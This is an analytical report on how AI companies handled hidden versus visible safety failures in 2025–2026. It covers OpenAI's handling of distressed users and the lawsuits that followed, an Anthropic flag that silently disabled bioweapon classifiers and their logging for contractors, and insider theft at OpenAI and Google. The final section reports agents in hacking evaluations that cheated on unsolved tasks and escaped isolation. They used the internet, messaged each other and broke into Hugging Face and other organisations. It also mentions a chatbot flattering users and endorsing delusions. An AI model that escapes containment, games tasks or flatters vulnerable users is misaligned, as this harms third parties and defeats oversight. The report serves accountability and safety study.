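On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale of the problem in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

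These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some people in any large population are in distress. They are also hard to measure, and OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

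OpenAI also estimated that an update on 3 October had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent, but it did not publish how often such replies occurred in ordinary use. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on technology, found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

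### The lawsuits and safeguards in late 2026

By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, up from 12 in February, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

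Florida also sued in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that the company put up a façade of safety, citing among other things its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

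Other plaintiffs make an accusation closer to visibility bias. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), victims' families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not alert the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty further complaints accusing executives of putting the company's public image before public safety. Internal messages supporting this claim would be much better evidence of motive than the dates of product changes.

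OpenAI has kept adding safeguards. It now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In 2026, it described work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. However, the Lebanese father in the San Francisco litigation alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son. His son died in April 2026, months after OpenAI made the main changes.

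Commercial pressure has also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### How long OpenAI took to act

The public record allows rough estimates of two intervals, from the first known internal warning to action and from publicity to action.

| Problem | Internal warning | Publicity | Action | Warning to action | Publicity to action |
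| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering update | Before 24 April 2025 | 25 April | New system prompt, 27 April | More than 3 days | About 2 days |
| Delusions encouraged in private chats | March 2025 | June | GPT-5, August | About 5 months | About 2 months |
| Teenagers at risk of suicide | No clear date | Raine suit, 26 August | Parental controls, 29 September | Unknown | 34 days |

OpenAI acted much faster on the flattering update than on harm in private conversations. But it had an older version of GPT-4o to restore, whereas teaching a model to recognise psychosis required definitions, new tests and help from clinicians. Some of the difference in speed would have existed even if both problems had been equally visible. The rollback may also have helped people with delusions somewhat, although no one has measured this.

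OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite the testers' warning is more revealing, because it could easily have kept the older version in place. It restored that version within days of the public complaints. This fits the bias explanation, but the company also learned from the complaints that the problem was much worse than "slightly off" had suggested. The decision to launch resembles BP's mistake at Texas City, where executives let a good injury rate outweigh warnings that were harder to measure.

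### Was the response proportionate?

A fault that reaches hundreds of millions of people deserves a fast response even if it does little harm to each of them. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, roughly 400 times the later estimate of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning. A preventable death is far more than 400 times as bad as an excessive compliment. But outsiders can't tell which problem had the greater expected harm without knowing how many vulnerable users received harmful replies. Flattery could also endanger people with delusions, which was another reason to act quickly.

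The size of the audience therefore justifies the rollback, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't looking for distress in private chats when it was already searching for fraud and influence campaigns. Visibility may be part of the reason, since influence campaigns attract political attention. But the company's safety tests also focused mainly on malicious users, not on lonely people who trust a chatbot too much. OpenAI may have overlooked the problem because it was wrong about where harm would come from.

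OpenAI's defence is that it can't predict every fault and that real-world use helps it find the ones its tests miss. This is the argument for gradual release, in which a company puts out improved models step by step and corrects them as it learns. The April update partly supports this argument, because users revealed within two days how serious the problem was.

But users report only what they notice and dislike. The people who tried the flattering version in A/B tests liked it, and a user may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that endorses their delusion. Rare harms also have little effect on average ratings. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a test on 100,000 people would include only about 70 of them. A company that relies on this feedback will therefore tend to fix visible faults first, even if its managers don't care about publicity.

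## One safeguard, two channels: Anthropic's contractor platforms

OpenAI's two problems needed different fixes, so its speed on one is weak evidence of how hard it tried on the other. A failure at Anthropic allows a closer comparison because it involved the same safeguard on two channels. From May 2025, Anthropic ran classifiers on its public products to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors worked with its models.

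Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* for that month, a 186-page assessment of how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. The fullest account of the episode is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the report at length.

### What the platforms are for

AI companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. Typically, a contractor writes a message, reads two or more replies and picks the best one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as a reward signal for training, as users' ratings did at OpenAI. Other contractors do red-teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour so the company can find weaknesses before someone else does.

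The vast majority of Anthropic's contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, as customers can, rather than only rate fixed sets of answers. Together they produced about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, screened these contractors. Anthropic now believes many vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, CB-1 covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

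### How one setting switched off two protections

On the public channel, the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, as Anthropic warns customers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. When a classifier flags a request, it can stop the exchange and leave a record that staff can examine later. The record matters because twenty odd questions about a pathogen from the same person may be significant even if each one alone may mean nothing.

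Traffic from the contractor platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Such a flag is useful because some evaluation runs require a model without its safeguards. But this one turned off the logging of hits as well as the blocking, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious conversations.

If the flag had turned off only the blocking, someone would probably have noticed the fault early, because red-teamers were deliberately asking about weapons and the logs would soon have filled with hits that the system hadn't blocked. With logging off too, the platforms recorded no hits, just as they would have if no one had asked about weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the computer security blog ai.rud.is, argues that an eleven-month gap that disabled its own logging is not a minor incident, whatever its consequences.

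### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, about nine months into the gap. It said the report assessed "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally. But in August it admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The safeguards Anthropic listed in February help explain the omission. It paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it searched for widely available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Both measures test whether someone can get past a running classifier, so neither would find a channel where the classifier is off. Anthropic also listed manual vetting of users it had deliberately exempted from the classifiers, but during that vetting about 50,000 other people were exempt by accident.

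In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these labels have no strict definition, so the size of the correction is unclear. Anthropic's admission that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" is more informative.

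The outside reviews Anthropic arranged would not have caught the gap either, because neither dealt with biological weapons. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report's section on models acting against their developers' intentions. The second review was also based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who had read the February weapons section on the same terms would have had no reason to ask about platforms that Anthropic had left out.

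### What the later review found

Because the logs were missing, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review the human side of the retained transcripts and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Neither | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

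Staff read all 62 transcripts in the third group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less firmly than they seem to. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for someone with bad intentions, and such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. That makes the 378 red-teaming transcripts an obvious place to look, but staff read about 8 per cent of them. If ten of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43 per cent chance of missing them all.

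Anthropic also pointed out that most of the conversations were short. It thinks a would-be attacker needs weeks of sustained help, so a few exchanges would not achieve much. thezvi disagrees, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single good answer could solve one. Conversation length is also a weak guide to how much help one person received, because the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. In the same report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defends keeping customers' data for 30 days by arguing that weapons work may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. That reasoning also applies to contractors.

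In Anthropic's favour, very few people want to build such weapons, and an outsider had no way to know that a job with a data-labelling firm gave access to an unfiltered model. Anthropic's most capable model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, was also much weaker than the models that followed in spring.

### The contractors with an API key

One of those stronger models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only a limited number of companies because it was so good at hacking. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had been using the model. They had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly.

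The route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them, and the biological classifiers again did not block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data. thezvi thinks biological misuse is unlikely here too, and worries more that someone used the access to train another model on Mythos Preview's answers (distillation).

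On 21 April, Bloomberg described a very similar case, in which a small group in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model from information that hackers had obtained earlier. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The two cases may be the same, although neither The Next Web nor the two bloggers connect them.

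This problem probably came to light within weeks because of the tip. Several people knew that they were using a model they shouldn't have had, and one of them could tell someone. But a contractor who never asked about pathogens would have had no idea that the classifiers were missing.

It is not clear how Anthropic found the larger gap. The tip may have prompted staff to look harder at the vendor platforms, since both problems ended in the same month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in early April, which could have turned up the flag instead. If the tip led to the discovery, outsiders deserve some of the credit for it, even though they could not see the fault themselves.

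### The public classifier that blocked too much

Customers complain when a classifier gets in their way. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its more advanced model Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, the system passed the question to a less capable model, Opus 5. This happened to people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for a biology class.

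On 7 August, a week before it disclosed the contractor gap, Anthropic announced a fix in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model.

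The fix came about two months after the launch. Customers had the model for only part of that time, because Anthropic disabled it in June to comply with a US government directive, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

The difference between two months and eleven is weak evidence that Anthropic cares more about the public channel, because the two faults were opposites. One was a broad classifier that blocked too much, which annoys customers and loses sales, and the other was a classifier that blocked nothing. Anthropic also chose the broad classifier knowing that it would frustrate people, because building a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That decision counts somewhat against visibility bias, since the company accepted a very visible nuisance to prevent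 a rare harm.

A less prominent fault makes a fairer comparison because, like the contractor gap, it left a safeguard too weak without inconveniencing anyone. Anthropic rewrites some of the text that Fable 5 produces between actions so that competitors can't easily train their own models on it. After the launch, a bug weakened this protection in one of the places where Fable 5 was available.

| Fault | Channel | Who would notice? | Duration |
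| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology classifier blocks too much | Public | Customers, immediately | About two months |
| Protection against copying is too weak | Public | Almost no one outside | A few days |
| Biology classifiers block and log nothing | Contractor | Almost no one outside | Eleven months |
| Contractors use models through an API key | Contractor | The contractors and anyone they told | Several weeks |

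The bug lasted only a few days even though customers had no reason to report it, so the contractor gap can't have lasted so long only because it was hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic may have been watching a new product closely in its first week. It also had a commercial reason to fix the bug, because the protection guards its own property.

### Error, neglect or bias?

Anthropic had already built the classifiers, and nobody seems to have decided that contractors needed less protection than customers. The flag was a mistake, so the contractor gap is not simply a case of a company spending too little on a hidden risk. If bias played a part, it affected how much effort went into looking for mistakes.

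Outsiders do much of the checking on Anthropic's public products. Customers complain, and paid bounty hunters look for vulnerabilities. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is far better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. No outsiders did the same for the contractor platforms. To be as likely to catch a fault there, Anthropic would have had to do more of its own checking than it did on its public products, and for eleven months it did too little. As with OpenAI's reliance on user feedback, this gap could arise even if Anthropic gave no thought to publicity.

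Other failures in the August report have a similar pattern. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In another case, an employee's AI agents ran unmonitored on sensitive computers, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. But Anthropic caught at least one hidden fault quickly. A bug was teaching a model to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. The bug made the model perform measurably worse on safety tests, and staff found it early enough to restart the training. How quickly Anthropic finds a fault seems to depend on whether the fault leaves a trace that somebody is looking at. Such traces can come from outsiders, a good test or an intact log.

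Anyone can sign up for a public product, while a contractor has to get hired, so it makes sense to guard the public route more heavily. That may not justify the difference in checking, though. The number of users is a poor measure of this risk, because a single capable attacker is enough and would prefer the easier route. Even a company that considered contractors much less dangerous than the public would want to know whether the contractors' classifiers were on, and checking takes very little work compared with building them.

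The disclosure explanation fits this case less well. When Anthropic revealed more about its contractor platforms, outsiders learned that the platforms lacked a protection the company had advertised. They did not discover unpublished safety work.

The best evidence that Anthropic wasn't mainly managing its reputation is that it published all this when no outsider appears to have known about the gap. Its policy required a risk report every few months, but Anthropic could have described the problem vaguely or redacted it. Instead it gave the numbers and changed its February verdict, partly, it says, so that other developers would check for the same fault.

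Still, about four months passed between the end of the gap and its disclosure, during which the February rating remained uncorrected. Publishing bad news inside a 186-page document may also harm a company's reputation less than announcing it separately. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) and most other coverage led with different findings, such as an unreleased model stronger than any the company sells. Candour can also improve a reputation. thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic after the disclosure because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about them.

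Anthropic asked an instance of Claude with access to internal documents to review the section on misalignment, and Claude objected that the company had redacted one of the most informative incidents in full. Anthropic published the objection and called Claude's criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted. According to The Next Web, no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other developers have similar gaps.

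## Breaches the public learned of late: OpenAI in 2023 and theft at Google

Anthropic disclosed its contractor gap although no outsider seems to have known about it. OpenAI, by contrast, did not tell the public that a hacker had broken into its internal messaging systems in early 2023, and the break-in became public only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. At Google, an engineer copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers for almost a year, and the company took nearly eight more months to find out. Neither the hacker nor the engineer is known to have taken model weights, but both cases involve internal risks that outsiders had little chance of noticing.

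### The break-in at OpenAI

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times story, relies on two anonymous people who knew about the incident. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Design details can save a competitor months of experiments, but the competitor still has to train a model, which it would not have to do if it stole the weights.

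At a company meeting in April 2023, executives told staff about the break-in. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

Whether a theft from an AI company involves customers' data is a poor guide to how serious the theft is. A thief could copy the weights of the company's best model without touching any customer's data, and by this test the company could keep quiet about that too. The executives' judgement about the hacker is also hard to rely on, because the FBI is better placed than OpenAI to work out whether a foreign government is behind a break-in, and OpenAI didn't ask it. The executives may have had good evidence that never became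 public.

A much more visible flaw became public in the same week as the break-in. On 2 July 2024, an engineer pointed out on X that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as plain text, which hackers could easily read. By 5 July OpenAI had patched the app to encrypt them, according to Fortune (2024). But that was probably a small job, and the Times reporters did not say how quickly OpenAI closed the hole the hacker had used. The two cases clearly differ in how soon the public found out, but OpenAI may have worked just as hard on both.

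### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, sent the board a memo about the risk that foreign actors would steal model weights or key technical secrets. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he called the company's protection against such theft "egregiously insufficient".

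According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. NDTV reports that he also said the board had "hassled leadership about security" and that leadership was very unhappy with him.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the news, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He denies that the document was sensitive, and says OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was a major reason for firing him. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns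 and that they "did not lead to his separation". The spokesperson added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal. The memo is better evidence, because OpenAI does not dispute that Aschenbrenner raised these concerns, and he did so months or more before the public heard of the break-in. That somewhat supports the bias explanation. But one employee's opinion doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, and OpenAI's head of security may have had good reasons to disagree. If the company did reprimand Aschenbrenner, the reprimand would also have discouraged other employees from reporting dangers that outsiders couldn't see.

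### How Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets for almost a year

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its AI supercomputers, which gave him legitimate access to confidential files about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 of these files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, one Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer and he founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either.

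Google first caught Ding after he uploaded more files on a separate occasion, on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information. He resigned on 26 December. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the statement.

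Google learned on about 29 December that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and only then found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had helped hide his absence from the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Google's records had therefore contained evidence of the theft for up to 19 months. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted so long partly because the logs were missing, but Google had the logs and nobody searched them for evidence of the theft. The investigator who questioned Ding on 8 December already knew that he had moved files to a personal account. Searching his history that day might have exposed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner and prevented the final download.

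### The verdict and sentence

The public learned of the case in March 2024, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment on four counts of trade-secret theft, as the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes. They later expanded the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. At trial they argued that 105 of the stolen documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

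On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand, finding that the evidence supported them, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the government any secrets.

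On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

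The maximum sentence was ten years for each count. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. If they are right, this theft did less harm than its publicity suggested, and a company could reasonably spend less on preventing such thefts. But Google's loss doesn't include any harm to other people if someone later misuses the technology.

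### What protecting model weights involves

The usual yardstick for this kind of security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. It defines five security levels by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
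| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

The report distinguishes 38 kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. This variety makes weights hard to protect. As an illustration, if a company's defences stopped each kind of attack 99 per cent of the time, an attacker who tried all 38 independently would still get in nearly a third of the time (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32 per cent). A company that fixes only the weakness it has read about in the news may be hardly any safer.

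To keep outsiders away from the weights, a company can store few copies, keep them on closely monitored machines, and limit how much data can leave those machines. Insiders are already past many of these barriers, so the company can also limit access to people whose work requires it, require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and investigate unusual activity. Some of these measures slow research down. multipliercg writes in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that the companies' security teams want more security but are trying not to delay development. These delays give a company a reason to underinvest in security even if it doesn't care what outsiders can see.

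RAND's scale measures protection against the theft of weights, so it applies only loosely to both cases. It also doesn't cover people who use a model without permission but never obtain its weights, as Anthropic's contractors did with Mythos Preview. Still, Ding is the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop. If OpenAI's executives were right about the hacker, a private individual got into the company's technical discussions, though a company would normally guard its weights better than a staff forum.

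In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies had nearly completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. The speaker cautioned that this was "not publicly stated anywhere", so it is one expert's guess, and companies may have improved since. If the estimate was roughly right, most of these companies could not yet count on stopping a determined insider. Outsiders can't tell which attackers Anthropic can now stop just from knowing that it has a company-wide security effort.

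### Did security improve before or after the news?

The two companies differed most in what they did once they knew about the theft.

| | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Early 2023 | May 2022 to May 2023 |
| Company knew | By April 2023 | About 29 December 2023 |
| Law enforcement | Not informed | FBI search on 6 January 2024 |
| Public learned | July 2024 | March 2024 |
| From company's knowledge to publicity | At least 15 months | About 10 weeks |

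OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that it "started investing in security years before ChatGPT", and therefore before the break-in. By the time the story appeared, OpenAI had also set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to that committee and to its board, so the story can't have prompted those steps. However, OpenAI set up the committee more than a year after the break-in, to address the risks of future technologies in general. Aschenbrenner had also begun to criticise OpenAI's security in public before the Times published, so OpenAI may already have been under some outside pressure.

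Google had extensive protections during the theft. According to the indictment, it monitored certain data transfers, logged employees' file uploads, used automated and human checks for suspicious logins, and restricted access to the most sensitive files more tightly. Google also limited the network access of staff who travelled to countries such as China. This supports the disclosure explanation, because a court case revealed substantial work on a hidden risk. But American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had a reason to present Google's security favourably. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the August ruling does not clear Google's security of blame.

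These dates and descriptions show that both companies were working on security before the thefts became public, but without budget figures, they don't show whether the companies spent more on it afterwards.

Some evidence from this period also supports the proportion explanation. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. On that view, weak protection of the weights endangered the companies' profits more than the public. But security that was proportionate in 2023 could be far too weak for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a company has to begin before its models become dangerous.

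### The cost of secrecy

OpenAI could have informed the FBI in confidence, or told the public about the break-in without revealing details that would help the next attacker. It did neither, so customers, investors and legislators had no chance to ask about the break-in for more than a year, and people inside the company had to press for better security without their support.

The RAND report aimed partly to give AI developers and policymakers a shared language for security. A company could tell the public that it had reached SL3, and have an independent auditor confirm it, without describing its defences. Thieves could still use the published levels to pick the weakest target. A confidential report to a government would avoid that problem, but customers and the press would put less pressure on the company.

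Google's experience also suggests why a company might hesitate to call the police. The FBI acted within days, but the prosecution made the theft public about two months later and led to a trial over some of Google's most valuable secrets.

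## Models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told the public. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into other organisations without anyone realising. Because this risk inside AI companies became widely known in about two weeks, the episode is a good test of how much the companies' effort to address it depends on publicity.

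### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, as Willison recounts, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. The company had stopped the attack but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

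OpenAI had been running both models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to exploit flaws in software. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had also accessed five customer datasets.

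OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Its own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the Axios article give these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI allowed in those tests.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
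- On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders in charge didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, and evaluations resumed after repairs.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs. The next day it connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble about seven weeks before the public did, and it now says it should have responded to them earlier. This supports the bias explanation, but less strongly than if managers had known in May that the models could attack another company. Different people held different pieces of the evidence. OpenAI also began stopping the runs before anyone outside the company had connected it to the attack, though by then Hugging Face's announcement had been public for three days.

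### Why companies test models without safeguards

OpenAI said the safeguards it puts on its products were "intentionally not enabled" because the evaluation was measuring hacking ability. That is a good reason. If a classifier blocks the model's attack, the company learns how well the classifier works, but not how dangerous the model is. It needs to know the danger to decide how strong the product's safeguards should be and how well to guard the model's weights.

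A test without safeguards must rely on isolation to keep the model away from real systems, and on staff review to catch failures of isolation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), such a test is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Review matters more as the number of tests grows. If isolation worked in 99.99 per cent of runs, for example, a company that did 141,000 runs would still have about 14 failures.

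But a company can turn off the blocking and keep watching, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the model's score until somebody steps in. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it worked. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

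OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, and the new system uses about 20 per cent as much as the models it monitors. The older monitoring covered training runs and internal coding agents, which outsiders can't see any better than evaluations, so it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply addresses visible risks first. The company was guarding against some hidden risks but misjudged which of them most needed monitoring.

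### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

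In each case, Claude was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular, both wrongly believed this. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

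Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. But Hugging Face had detected its attacker and reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions. The same kind of accident can therefore be visible or hidden depending on how closely the victim watches its systems, so an AI company that waits for victims to complain will miss attacks on those with the weakest security.

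Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. It later tested this and reported in September that the hacking classifiers on Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents. Claude was therefore under tighter control when customers used it than when Anthropic tested it. Controls were also looser on Anthropic's contractor platforms than for customers, because the company had accidentally switched off the classifiers there. For the tests, it switched them off deliberately and for a good reason, but it mistakenly relied on isolation that nobody had checked properly.

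The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in another set of runs with internet access, while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

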